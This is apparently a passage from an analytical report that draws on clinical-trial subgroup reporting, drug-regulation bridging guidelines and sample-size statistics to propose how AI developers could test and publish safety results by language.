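Researchers now enrol more women, but the audits found little change in how often they report results by sex. In the 2009 sample, 25% of the trials open to both sexes reported any outcome by sex. In the 2015 sample, 26% either did so or accounted for sex in the analysis. Only 13% of the 2015 trials analysed or reported outcomes by race or ethnicity. Geller and colleagues concluded that NIH's policies had not significantly increased such reporting, and recommended that journals enforce it.

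That is a poor result for a law that had been in force for more than 20 years, but the law did not directly require researchers to publish the analyses the auditors were looking for. Until the end of 2017, researchers had to plan a valid analysis and report it to NIH, but they could leave it out of the published article. The 2015 sample predates the requirement to post results on a public registry, so it cannot show whether that requirement has worked.

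Researchers are much better at reporting who took part than at reporting results by group. The audit of children's trials found high rates of reporting race and ethnicity both in journals and on ClinicalTrials.gov. *Trends in participant race and sex reporting in lung cancer* found that reporting of participants' sex in phase III trials had improved but that reporting of race lagged behind. Researchers can report that 12% of a trial's patients were Black without publishing separate results for them. A developer does the equivalent when it lists the languages it tested but publishes only one pooled rate.

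Without a firm requirement, reporting can also vary widely from year to year. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* looked at research on AI systems for eye disease, including 90 studies with NIH funding. The share of these 90 reporting race rose from 11% in 2020 to 72% in 2021, then fell to 18% in 2022. These studies were not clinical trials, and the numbers in some years were small, but Anthropic's reporting by language was similarly inconsistent, with tables appearing for a few releases and then stopping.

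The audits suggest that a language rule should require developers to publish their results by language, in a place where anyone can see whether they are missing. If the rule only requires developers to test or to plan an analysis, many results will probably go unpublished. Compliance might be easier to secure for AI than for clinical trials, because NIH deals with thousands of research teams, whereas a handful of companies build most frontier models, and a journalist could check every major system card in an afternoon.

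### Whether anyone learned more

These rules were meant to show whether treatments work differently in different people, but their record is weakest on that point. *Despite the FDA's Five-Year Plan, Black Patients Remain Inadequately Represented in Clinical Trials for Drugs* (Green, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) compared approvals before and after the action plan that followed the 2012 law. Black patients' enrolment was typically about a third of what it should have been, given how common the diseases were among them. Fewer than 20% of the drugs had any reported data on benefits or side effects in Black patients.

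Small numbers explain much of this. If a trial has 600 participants and 5% are Black, there are 30 Black patients, about 15 of whom received the drug. A side effect that affects one patient in 50 has about a 74% chance of not appearing among those 15. The FDA can honestly report that it found no difference, or that it could not tell, but Black patients learn almost nothing from either statement.

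More reporting would not solve this by itself, and it could do harm if readers took "no difference found" to mean "no difference". The medical rules required inclusion and, later, publication, but they mostly did not specify the sample size needed for an informative result. A rule for AI could specify it from the start.

The record shows some benefits. Some differences in how men and women respond to drugs have led the FDA to change doses or labels. Data by group can also be combined across trials that are too small to show a difference on their own, provided the data are published in a consistent form. Results from several AI models on the same Yoruba prompts could be combined in the same way, but developers currently use different private test sets, so outsiders could not combine their results even if every company published them.

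### Whether a result from one region holds in another

The closest medical parallel to using an AI model in a new language may be selling a drug in a new country. A company that has tested a drug in Europe must show that the results apply to Japanese patients before selling it in Japan, but repeating every trial there would be slow and expensive. Two guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the industry agree on common standards, address this problem.

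The first, ICH E5, dates from 1998. It divides the reasons a drug might act differently in a new region into intrinsic factors, which are traits of the patient such as genes, body size and organ function, and extrinsic factors in the patient's surroundings, such as diet, medical practice and how doctors diagnose the disease. The regulator first checks whether the foreign data meet its standards, and then whether the drug is likely to be sensitive to these factors. A drug is more likely to be sensitive if the margin between a useful and a harmful dose is narrow, or if the body breaks it down mainly through an enzyme that varies genetically.

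If the drug seems unlikely to act differently in the new region, the regulator may accept the foreign results as they are. Otherwise, it can ask for a bridging study, a smaller study that tests whether the original results apply there. This might measure how the drug moves through the bodies of Japanese volunteers, or compare several doses in Japanese patients. If the response matches, the regulator can rely on the full foreign evidence. If the drug is similarly safe and effective but at a different dose, adjusting the dose may be enough. If the difference is larger, the regulator may ask for a new full trial.

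A developer could treat languages the same way. It would run its full safety test in, say, English, Hindi and Arabic, and a smaller bridging test in Marathi using a fixed subset of the same prompts. If the model answered the subset about as safely in Marathi as in Hindi, the developer could cite the Hindi results as evidence for Marathi. If it did noticeably worse, Marathi would need the full test. This would make it affordable to cover dozens of languages and would be particularly useful for the more expensive weapons tests.

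It is hard to know in advance which languages are sensitive. E5 relies on pharmacology, which can often explain why a drug would act differently in another population, but language models have no comparable theory. The amount of available text, the most obvious explanation, did not account for the gaps that Ning and colleagues measured in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A regulator could not safely exempt any language by argument alone, so it would have to require at least a small test in every covered language. Each bridging study would also apply to only one model.

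The second guideline, ICH E17, adopted in 2017, covers trials that run in several regions at once under a single plan. Such a trial is normally designed to estimate one overall effect, and under E17 the company should decide beforehand how many participants each region will contribute. The guideline describes several ways to do this, which could easily be used to divide test prompts among languages. Suppose a developer can run 6,000 prompts across ten languages, and English accounts for 60% of use and Swahili for 0.5%.

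| Method | English prompts | Swahili prompts |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 3,600 | 30 |
| Equal numbers | 600 | 600 |
| At least 300 each, the rest by use | 2,100 | 315 |

Allocating the sample by use gives the best estimate of the average user's experience but almost no information about Swahili. Equal numbers suit comparisons between languages. The third method is a compromise, and E17 favours a balance between practical recruitment and enough information about each region. E17 also discusses enrolling enough patients in each region to prove from that region's data alone that the drug works, but warns that this would defeat the purpose of a joint trial. That objection is weaker for AI because an adequate sample in each language may cost little compared with training the model.

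E17 also allows companies to pool regions that would be too small alone. They must choose the pools when they plan the trial, and they need a reason to expect similar responses, such as similar genetics or medical practice. A company might combine several East Asian countries, or people of similar ancestry who live in different regions. Because the company names the pools before seeing the results, it cannot later hide a region's bad result by merging that region into a larger one.

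A developer with 200 prompts each in Danish, Norwegian and Swedish could likewise announce beforehand that it would report a single Scandinavian result based on all 600. This seems reasonable because the languages are so closely related, although nobody has shown that related languages have similar unsafe response rates. Pooling all "low-resource languages" would be much harder to defend, since they have little in common besides a shortage of text, and a model may be safe in one and unsafe in another. The developer could publish the pooled rate, which is more precise, alongside each language's own rate and its wider margin of error, so that readers could see whether one language was making the pooled result worse.

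## Trial subgroup findings that held and findings that failed

If developers must publish a result for every language, some of the differences they publish will be due to chance. Medical researchers have had this problem with subgroup results for decades. In a few well-known cases, later evidence has helped show which differences were real.

### Aspirin and star signs

The ISIS-2 trial enrolled 17,187 people with a suspected heart attack at 417 hospitals between 1985 and 1987. Half, chosen at random, received aspirin every day for a month, and the other half received a placebo. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported that 9.4% of the aspirin patients died of heart attacks, strokes or other vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 11.8% of the placebo patients. Aspirin reduced the odds of such a death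 by 23%.

The Lancet asked for results by subgroup, so the researchers included an analysis by astrological sign as a warning to readers. With aspirin, the odds of death were 9% higher among patients born under Gemini or Libra and 28% lower among those born under the other ten signs. The researchers wrote that the overall result was the best estimate for every sign.

An interaction test, which checks whether an effect differs between subgroups, would not have shown that the star-sign finding was spurious. The published figures give a P value of about 0.002, meaning that if aspirin worked equally well in both groups, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 500 trials. But the 12 signs form 66 possible pairs, and the researchers chose this pair after seeing who had died, so the chance that at least one pair would look this extreme is as high as one in eight.

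The pattern can also change with the period over which deaths are counted. *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, a table from the cancer trialists' group EBCTCG, includes the earlier ISIS-1 trial of the heart drug atenolol. Over the first two days, the drug appeared to cut deaths by 71% among Leos and by an average of 24% among people born under the other signs. When the researchers counted deaths over the first week, only Scorpios benefited significantly.

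In ISIS-2, aspirin's apparent effect on deaths varied about as much across two medically relevant subgroups as it did across star signs. Aspirin seemed not to prevent deaths among people with diabetes or those who had already had a heart attack, but the researchers doubted both findings. Among patients with a previous heart attack, for example, aspirin clearly reduced the number who had another in hospital, from 66 to 38.

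An early trial suggested that aspirin prevented strokes in men with warning symptoms but not in women. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) recount in *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* that many doctors withheld aspirin from women with these symptoms for years, until later studies failed to find the difference.

### A planned subgroup that failed in a second trial

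The star-sign analysis was unplanned, but even a carefully planned analysis can give a false result. *Does Characterization of Phenotypic Heterogeneity Provide Mechanistic Insights* (Packer, Schiattarella and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, in patients with heart failure.

In the first trial, PRAISE-1, the researchers randomised patients separately according to whether coronary artery disease had caused their heart failure, and named this beforehand as their main subgroup comparison. Overall, amlodipine made no clear difference to deaths and hospital admissions (P = 0.31). Patients with coronary disease did not benefit, but among those without it the risk of death was 46% lower with the drug. The interaction test gave P = 0.004, and researchers suggested that the drug might work by relieving spasms in the heart's small blood vessels.

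The same investigators then ran PRAISE-2 in patients without coronary disease, with the same protocol and dose. The risk of death was 9% higher with amlodipine. The 95% confidence interval ran from an 8% reduction to a 29% increase, so the trial nearly ruled out a benefit near 46%.

Packer and colleagues list three more heart failure trials in which a pre-specified difference between subgroups was statistically significant but did not reappear in later trials. In one of them, the drug perindopril seemed to cut risk by 62% in patients who had previously had a heart attack. None of the three drugs had worked in its trial as a whole. They argue that such trials are especially unreliable for identifying patients who respond, because researchers disappointed by the overall result search the subgroups for a benefit. These examples support an argument against subgroup research in heart failure,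 so they are not a fair sample of all subgroup findings. Some of the later trials also used related drugs rather than the same one.

An AI developer could be in the same position if, after it retrains a model, the unsafe response rate barely changes overall but falls sharply in Korean. The developer should repeat the test with new Korean prompts before announcing an improvement for Korean speakers.

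### Worse results in the United States

The PLATO trial compared two drugs that prevent blood clots, ticagrelor and the older clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack or a related emergency. According to *A new paradigm shift in antithrombotic therapy*, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor had a heart attack or stroke or died of vascular causes within a year, compared with 11.7% of those on clopidogrel. *The PARTHENON Clinical Development Program* reports that among American patients the rate was higher on ticagrelor (11.9%) than on clopidogrel (9.5%).

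Taken alone, the American difference could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.15). *Ticagrelor Use in Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports P = 0.045 for the interaction between treatment and region, which is weak evidence for an unexpected finding. Schandelmaier and colleagues use PLATO as an example of a difference that chance may well explain.

Researchers then looked for a cause and found that American patients took much more aspirin. More than half of them (53.6%) took at least 300 milligrams a day, compared with 1.7% of patients elsewhere. Among Americans on these high doses, the risk was 62% higher with ticagrelor than with clopidogrel, while among those taking 100 milligrams or less it was 27% lower. Both estimates are imprecise, and either could be due to chance.

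The aspirin explanation is plausible because patients on low doses of aspirin also did better on ticagrelor in the rest of the world. *Variation in Patient Profiles and Outcomes in US and Non-US Subgroups* reports that three independent teams thought aspirin could explain part of the regional gap. But doctors chose the aspirin doses, so patients on high doses may have differed in other ways. Researchers also proposed the explanation only after seeing the result. *Review of the Ticagrelor Trials Evidence Base* still calls aspirin dose one potential explanation.

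The FDA nevertheless put its strongest kind of warning on ticagrelor, against combining it with more than 100 milligrams of aspirin a day. The precaution was sensible even if the explanation is wrong, because patients lose little by taking a lower dose of aspirin. The ISIS-2 researchers had already noted that higher doses upset the stomach more and did not seem to work better.

A gap between languages could similarly come from something that merely varies with language. If a model does badly in Telugu because it handles Roman letters poorly, the developer needs to fix that, and the same fix may help Hindi speakers. The published result for Telugu would still be correct, and the gap would have prompted the developer to look for the cause.

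### A sex difference in blood levels

The FDA had firmer evidence of a sex difference when it changed the dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem. After complaints that people were drowsy and driving badly the next morning, the agency required companies to measure how much of the drug remained in the blood. *Pharmacotherapy Treatment Options for Insomnia* reports that 15% of women and 3% of men had significantly high levels eight hours after taking it. *Fast-Acting Sublingual Zolpidem for Middle-of-the-Night Wakefulness* reports that women clear the drug more slowly than men and can have blood levels as much as 40% higher.

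In 2013 the FDA halved the recommended starting dose of zolpidem for women, from 10 to 5 milligrams for standard tablets and from 12.5 to 6.25 for the slow-release version. About two-thirds of American users are women, according to *Effect of CYP3A4 metabolism on sex differences in the pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics*, so if the FDA was right, the old dose was too high for many of the drug's users.

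The difference in blood levels has held up, but its practical importance is disputed. *Gender differences in spontaneous adverse event reports associated with zolpidem* cites a reanalysis of earlier data, which also found that women clear the drug more slowly and that body weight did not explain this. It found no sex difference in how well the drug worked or in side effects. That doesn't prove the lower dose was unnecessary, since accidents the next morning are rare and a small study could miss them.

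The zolpidem case is the most similar of these to a safety test by language, because researchers directly measured one quantity, the level of the drug in the blood, and compared it between groups. An unsafe response rate, like a blood level, is an indirect measure of harm.

### How often subgroup claims survive

Reviews of many trials suggest that failures are common and that most claims are never retested. Wallach and colleagues (2017), summarised in Maestro Database's *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of sub group claims* (2017), examined 117 claims of subgroup differences in the abstracts of randomised trials. The trials' own data supported only 46 of them. Researchers had tried to confirm five of those 46, and none of the attempts produced a statistically significant interaction.

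Five retests is a small sample, and some of them may have been too small to detect a real difference. But if half of the supported claims were true and every retest could detect a true one, all five claims would fail only about 3% of the time.

A common error is to treat a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another as evidence that the effect differs between them. The EBCTCG table illustrates this with an invented trial that splits patients by whether they were born on an odd or even date. Among those with odd birthdays, 22 of 500 treated patients die, compared with 38 of 500 untreated patients, a statistically significant difference. Among those with even birthdays, the figures are 18 and 22, and the difference is not significant. Chance alone would produce a contrast this large about one time in eight.

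An interaction test would guard against this error, but researchers often omit it. *Subgroup Analysis in Pulmonary Hypertension-Specific Therapy Clinical Trials* found that only three of the 11 trials that claimed a difference between subgroups reported the results of an interaction test. Readers of a table by language could make the same mistake. If a model's unsafe response rate is significantly above 5% in Hindi but not in Bengali, it doesn't follow that the model is less safe in Hindi than in Bengali.

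### Why it matters which came first

A gap in Swahili results is more likely to be due to chance if the developer singled out Swahili after looking through 40 languages (a post hoc analysis) than if it named Swahili in advance (a pre-specified one), even when the numbers are identical. Looking through 40 languages gives 40 opportunities for a gap to appear by chance, instead of one. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* warns that no significance test is reliable for a difference that researchers noticed only after looking at the data.

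Post hoc explanations have the same weakness. Someone who sees a bad result in Swahili can blame the shortage of Swahili training data. The same person could have blamed indirect refusals if Japanese had come out worst, or the model's greater exposure to English jailbreaks if English had. An explanation is much better evidence if someone used it to predict the result.

A plan that lists every possible subgroup offers little protection, because researchers can still pick out whichever result looks striking. A useful plan also states the expected direction of each difference, such as a higher unsafe response rate in Swahili than in English. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* examined 356 plans for studies that combine patient data from several trials. Of these, 94% included subgroup comparisons, but only 4% stated a direction. Among the 166 published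 reports that the reviewers could match to a plan, 77% left out at least one planned comparison and 60% added unplanned ones.

However, a developer shouldn't be able to dismiss a bad result just because nobody planned to look for it. In its *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019), the European Medicines Agency does not accept the lack of a plan as an argument against an adverse finding, because ignoring every unplanned finding of harm would give companies a reason to leave the most worrying subgroups out of their plans. A company has to argue instead that the finding is implausible or that other trials do not show it.

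### Two sets of criteria

Methodologists have proposed many checklists for judging subgroup claims. For *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (2020), Schandelmaier and colleagues found 30 earlier sets of criteria and, with a panel of experts, reduced them to one short form, ICEMAN. For a single trial, the user answers five questions:

1. Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference?
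2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
4. Did they test only a few possible differences, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If the subgroups came from dividing a scale such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut-off points?

Each question has four possible answers, with explicit thresholds. For example, a P value above 0.05 counts heavily against a claim, and one of 0.005 or less counts strongly in its favour. Testing three or fewer possible differences is good, and testing more than ten without correction is bad. The user then rates the claim from very low credibility (less than a 25% chance that the difference is real) to high credibility (more than 75%). Two seriously bad answers usually limit a claim to low credibility, even if the other answers are good. For claims of low credibility, the manual advises using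 the overall result for every subgroup.

A subgroup claim with one or two weaknesses can still be fairly credible. In a trial of tranexamic acid, which reduces bleeding, the drug cut deaths from bleeding by 32% when injured patients received it within an hour, but seemed to increase those deaths by 44% when given after three hours. Little earlier evidence supported this difference, but the researchers had chosen the time periods in advance and reported that they had predicted the direction of the difference, and the interaction test gave P < 0.0001. The manual rates the claim as moderately credible.

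ICEMAN's developers acknowledge that its thresholds are partly arbitrary. They also cannot yet say how well the ratings predict which claims are true, because researchers rarely repeat the original studies.

The European guideline gives more weight to a plausible mechanism and to replication in independent data. Interaction tests often miss real differences, so the agency, unlike ICEMAN, uses them only to flag findings for further study and recommends a more lenient threshold than the usual 0.05. Each approach suits its purpose, since ICEMAN is designed mainly to stop people from believing false claims, while a regulator also has to worry about overlooking a group of patients whom a drug harms.

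### A safety gap found in Swahili

Suppose a tester gives a model 300 harmful requests in each of 40 languages. The model helps with 27 of the 300 requests (9%) in Swahili and an average of 5% in the other 39 languages. The tester announces that the model is unsafe in Swahili.

If the true rate in Swahili were also 5%, the chance of 27 or more unsafe answers would be about 0.3%. But if all 40 languages had a true rate of 5%, the chance that at least one would reach 9% would be about 10%, so the Swahili result is weaker evidence than it first appears. The table applies the criteria to the tester's claim, except for the question about cut-off points, which doesn't apply to languages.

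| Criterion | After the search of 40 languages | What would make the claim more credible |
|---|---|---|
| Stated direction | Nobody predicted a problem in Swahili | The tester predicts a higher rate in Swahili before a second test |
| Interaction test | Strong, but only if the search is ignored | A clear gap between Swahili and the other languages on new prompts |
| Few hypotheses | 40 languages | Swahili is the only language in question |
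| Plausible mechanism | Little Swahili safety data, suggested afterwards | Evidence that the model or its filters recognise fewer harmful requests in Swahili |
| Replication | None | A similar gap in a second set of prompts, preferably from another team |

Under ICEMAN, the claim would have low credibility at most, because it was not predicted and there were many languages. Someone following the manual would use the average of about 5% for Swahili and note the uncertainty.

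That seems too sceptical for language models. ICEMAN's developers assume that most claimed differences between patients are false, whereas researchers have repeatedly found real differences in safety between languages. For example, the results from Zhang and colleagues would support the claim for a GPT model, because GPT models often did worst in Swahili, but would support it much less for a Grok model. The finding also concerns possible harm, so under the European approach the developer couldn't dismiss it as unplanned.

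The developer can instead retest the model. It could write 1,000 new harmful requests, have Swahili speakers check the translations and the grades, and announce beforehand that it will treat the gap as confirmed if the unsafe response rate is at least 7%. A model with a true rate of 5% would have less than a 1% chance of reaching that threshold, while one with a true rate of 9% would have about a 99% chance. The new prompts should cover the same kinds of harm in the same proportions as the old ones. The developer should run them in several other languages too, to check whether the new prompts are harder than the old ones.

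Running the original 300 prompts again would not be enough, because if ten of them were mistranslated, those ten would probably produce misleading results again. Even if the gap is real, the developer should also expect the new rate to be somewhat below 9%, because the tester singled out Swahili for having the highest rate, and luck probably contributed to that result.

A developer who gets a surprising result in one language can usually check it before release. A model can answer 1,000 requests in hours, and checking the translations and grades might take a few days. In medicine, a retest can take years, so researchers have an excuse for leaving most subgroup claims untested. ISIS-2 took almost three years just to enrol its patients.

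Because retests are easy to run, a developer could also repeat the Swahili test until the gap disappeared and publish only the last result. A reporting rule should therefore require developers to publish the first result, every retest, the number of languages tested, and the date they chose the threshold.

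## How many test prompts each language needs

A retest with 1,000 prompts can give a clear result where a first test with 300 did not, because chance affects larger samples less. A developer can calculate beforehand how many prompts it needs in each language. The number depends on whether the developer wants to estimate a rate, rule out a rare failure or detect a gap between languages.

### The margin of error for one language

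In the joint government test, human graders accepted about 85% of one model's answers. Suppose a tester gets that result from 100 prompts in Telugu. A different 100 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide written at Anthropic, measures this chance variation by the standard error:

standard error = √( *p* (1 − *p*) ÷ *n* )

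Here *p* is the share of acceptable answers and *n* is the number of prompts. For the Telugu result, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 100), or 3.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, on either side of 85%, so the true rate is probably between 78% and 92%.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts. At a rate of 85%, the margin would be 2.6 points with all 699 prompts of the joint test and 5.8 points with the 148 prompts in the Cantonese set. The table gives the margin for two unsafe response rates, and the highest rate that remains plausible if the model fails on none of the test prompts.

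| Prompts in one language | Margin if 15% of answers are unsafe | Margin if 5% are unsafe | Highest plausible rate if none are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 7.0 | ± 4.3 | 3% |
| 300 | ± 4.0 | ± 2.5 | 1% |
| 1,000 | ± 2.2 | ± 1.4 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | ± 1.3 | ± 0.8 | 0.1% |

The simple formula is unreliable when failures are rare. For two unsafe answers in 100, it gives 2% ± 2.7 points, which includes rates below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this and runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free software library that calculates Wilson intervals and most of the other quantities in this section, so calculating the statistics costs a developer almost nothing.

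### When the model never fails

If a model gives no unsafe answers to 300 harmful requests in Hindi, the developer can publish an unsafe-answer rate of 0%, but the true rate may be higher. A model with a true rate of 1% would have a 5% chance (0.99 to the 300th power) of answering all 300 safely. The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%.

If the grader finds no unsafe answers to *n* prompts, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of unsafe answers at about 3 ÷ *n*. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% or higher therefore takes about 3,000 prompts, or about 6,000 if the grader catches only half of the unsafe answers.

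*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also applies within subgroups, such as older patients. A developer that runs 3,000 prompts across ten languages without a failure can rule out an overall failure rate above 0.1%, but with 300 prompts in each language, it can rule out only a rate above 1% for each.

Drug regulators accept similar limits. The FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) covers drugs for long-term use against non-life-threatening conditions. It calls for about 1,500 people to take such a drug before approval, at least 100 of them for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious side effect, the company can be reasonably sure that no more than 3% of patients would have one within a year. The FDA does not expect trials to characterise side effects that occur in fewer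 than one in 1,000 patients.

That limit is less reassuring for a language model, because someone who wants dangerous information can ask many times. An upper limit of 1% may be good enough for requests about illegal drugs, but it offers little reassurance about biological weapons.

### Detecting a gap between two languages

Suppose the true unsafe response rate is 3% in English and 6% in Hindi. With 100 prompts in each language, a tester should expect about three failures in English and six in Hindi, but could fairly easily see more failures in English by chance.

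Testers usually plan for 80% statistical power and accept a 5% chance of finding a gap where there is none. This requires a true gap of 2.8 times its standard error. A true gap of 1.96 standard errors would be statistically significant only half the time, and the extra 0.84 raises this to 80%.

If the tester uses *n* different prompts in each language, the standard error of the gap is √( (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ *n* ), or √(0.0855 ÷ *n*). The required number is therefore:

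*n* = 2.8² × 0.0855 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 745 prompts per language

Medical researchers plan trials in nearly the same way. The protocol for an infertility trial, *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)*, calculates that detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 50% takes 388 patients per group, then raises this to 430, mainly to allow for dropouts. Translators reject some prompts, so a developer should likewise start with a few more than it needs.

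The required number rises steeply as the gap narrows:

| True unsafe response rates | Prompts needed per language |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 72 |
| 5% and 10% | 431 |
| 3% and 6% | 745 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,313 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,146 |

A small test can therefore expose a language in which a model is very unsafe, but it is unlikely to find small differences between languages. With 300 prompts per language, a tester has only about a 43% chance of detecting the gap between 3% and 6%, so a developer who runs such a test and reports "no significant difference" has learned very little.

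### Using the same prompts in both languages

A developer can usually use fewer prompts if it translates the same set into every language. Some requests are hard for a model to handle safely in any language, and with matched prompts these affect both languages' failure rates equally. The gap between the rates then depends only on the prompts that fail in one language and not in the other.

The table shows what 1,000 matched prompts might look like if the unsafe response rate is 3% in English and 6% in Hindi.

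| | Safe in English | Unsafe in English |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe in Hindi** | 925 | 15 |
| **Unsafe in Hindi** | 45 | 15 |

Here 4.5% of the prompts fail only in Hindi and 1.5% fail only in English. If *d* is the share that fail in exactly one language (6%) and *g* is the gap (3%), the number of prompts needed is:

*n* = ( 1.96 √*d* + 0.84 √(*d* − *g*²) )² ÷ *g*² ≈ 520

This is McNemar's formula. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi, used it to plan a comparison of two screening tests. The developer needs 520 prompts per language instead of 745 and has to write only one set.

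The saving depends on how much the failures overlap. If every prompt that failed in English also failed in Hindi, 260 prompts would be enough. If failures in the two languages were unrelated, the developer would need about 750 and save only the work of writing a second set. Zhang and colleagues found a lot of extra difficulty specific to one prompt in one language, so developers should not count on a large overlap.

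Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on a similar calculation for a three-point gap between two models, which gave 969. That calculation assumes scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Scores vary less when nearly all the answers are safe, so 520 prompts are enough here.

Readers can't do the paired calculation from two published rates, because they don't know which prompts failed in both languages. Miller advises developers who compare models to publish the paired differences and their standard errors. A developer who compares languages could publish the same figures, or the four counts in a table like the one above.

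Matched prompts also make the pooled result less precise than the same number of unrelated prompts would. Miller gives the example of a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. On results from Anthropic's models, the correct standard error was 1.88 times as large as the one calculated as if all 2,500 questions were unrelated, so the test was about as informative as 700 unrelated questions. A developer that ignores this will publish too narrow a margin of error for its pooled unsafe response rate.

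### The likeness to a crossover trial

Doctors use the same idea in a crossover trial, where each patient receives both treatments in random order. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that such a trial can in theory be as precise as an ordinary trial that has twice as many patients, because each patient serves as their own control. It needs even fewer patients because one person's results usually vary less than results from different people. In a safety test, the prompts correspond to patients and the languages to treatments.

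Crossover trials suit only some conditions. According to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, the illness has to stay stable throughout the trial and the first treatment has to wear off before the second begins. Researchers often leave a "washout" period between treatments to let the first wear off.

Testing a language model largely avoids these problems. If the tester puts each prompt in a new conversation, the English answer cannot affect the Hindi one. The model also stays the same between runs unless the developer updates it or its filters, so the tester should run all languages on the same version.

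Translation is the weak point when comparing languages using the same set of prompts, because a mistranslated prompt is a different request. Adding more prompts translated in the same way won't correct for that.

### Repeated runs are not new prompts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open models, at several settings for randomness. Depending on the model, the responses to 18% to 28% of the prompts did not all get the same grade.

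For estimating the unsafe response rate in a language, testing a new prompt helps more than rerunning an old one. Larsen concludes that one run per prompt is not enough, which is right for learning how a model handles a particular request. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the most common result for that prompt 92.5% of the time.

How much more depends on the within-prompt correlation, *ρ*. It is 1 if the model always gives the same result on a given prompt, and 0 if repeated runs differ as much as runs of different prompts. If a tester runs *n* prompts *K* times each, the results carry as much information as this number of independent prompts:

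*n* × *K* ÷ ( 1 + (*K* − 1) × *ρ* )

With 100 prompts, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 ÷ 5.5, or about 182. Even unlimited repeats could not raise it above 200. Zhang and colleagues ran 315 prompts ten times in each language for each model configuration. Under the same assumption, those 3,150 responses are equivalent to about 573 independent prompts.

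The correlation between runs of the same prompt may be higher than 0.5. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. At the median correlation, running 100 prompts ten times each would give about as much information as running 130 prompts once. These were coding tests at a fairly low randomness setting, so the correlation may differ in safety tests.

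Testers who count repeated runs of the same prompt as separate prompts will publish margins of error that are too narrow. Zhou and colleagues found that the correct intervals for performance on new problems were about twice as wide. This mistake seems to be part of a broader problem. Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

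Repeats are still useful when new prompts are expensive. The best number of runs per prompt is √( (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *ρ* × *c* ), where *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same prompt and *c* is the cost of a new prompt divided by the cost of another run. If the correlation is 0.5 and a translated and checked prompt costs 25 times as much as another run, the best number is five. If people grade every answer, each run costs more and the best number falls. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, which is enough to estimate the correlation.

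Running each prompt several times also helps measure the danger from a persistent user. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

### Why trials need four or sixteen times as many patients

Clinical trials need far larger samples to compare subgroups than to measure an overall effect. *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) simulated trials with two equal groups of patients, such as men and women. Detecting an interaction (a difference in treatment effect between the groups) as large as the overall effect took four times as many patients as detecting the overall effect, and detecting one less than a fifth as large took at least 100 times as many. *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes and colleagues, 2004) reported that a trial with 80%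 power to detect the overall effect has only 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size.

The factor of four comes from subtracting one difference from another. The overall effect is the difference between the averages for treated and untreated patients, with half the patients in each group. The interaction is the effect in men minus the effect in women, so it combines four averages, each from a quarter of the patients. This doubles the standard error, and halving it again takes four times as many patients.

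*Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* gives the example of a breast cancer trial that might need 120 patients per group to detect a drug's overall effect, but 449 per group to show that the drug works only against high-grade tumours.

The statistician Andrew Gelman argues that estimating an interaction usually takes sixteen times the sample needed to estimate the overall effect. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), he assumes that the interaction is half as large as the overall effect. For example, if a treatment has an effect of 25 in one group and 15 in the other, the interaction is 10 and the average effect is 20. The interaction also has twice the standard error, so it is four times as hard to distinguish from noise, and making up that difference takes 4², or sixteen, times the sample. A trial with 80% power for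 the overall effect would have about 10% power for this interaction, and statistically significant estimates of the interaction would on average be more than three times too large.

Gelman says the factor of sixteen depends on the assumed size of the interaction. It would be four if the effects were 30 and 10, and one if they were 40 and 0.

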